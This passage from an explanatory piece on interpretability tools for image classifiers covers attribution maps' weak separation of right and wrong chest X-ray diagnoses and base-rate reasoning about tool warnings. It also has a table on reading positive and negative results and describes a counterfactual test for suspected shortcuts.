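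For the convolutional network, the maps' separation score (0.5 is chance) was 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011. A sensible-looking map is therefore a poor reason to trust a diagnosis. The maps may still represent the networks accurately, since a network can base a diagnosis on the lungs and still get it wrong.

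### What a positive or negative result means

The value of a tool's warning depends on how often the tool also flags networks that don't use the shortcut. Suppose 20% of networks use a certain shortcut, and a tool flags 80% of those and 50% of the others. Of 100 networks, it flags 16 that use the shortcut and 40 that don't, so a flagged network has a 29% chance of using it. If the tool flagged only 5% of the others, the chance would be 80%. Tests with planted shortcuts can estimate both rates, but the estimates may be too favourable because planted shortcuts are often stronger than natural ones.

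| Tool | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | The highlighted region is worth testing. It may only be conspicuous. | Weak evidence, especially if the pictures lack the shortcut or it is diffuse, like blur. |
| Concept test or probe | The network encodes the concept or something that goes with it. | Applies only to the concepts on the list. |
| Synthesised input | If the pattern works on new pictures, the weakness is real, whether planted or natural. | This search found nothing for this class. Other triggers may exist. |
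| Sufficient input subset | These pixels are enough for this network. It may use others on the full picture. | This search found no small set. A shortcut may still contribute to the decision. |

Whenever an interpretability tool flags a possible shortcut, a user can test it the way researchers confirm a planted one, by changing only the suspected cue in many pictures and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. As a control, the user can make equally large changes elsewhere in the pictures and count again.
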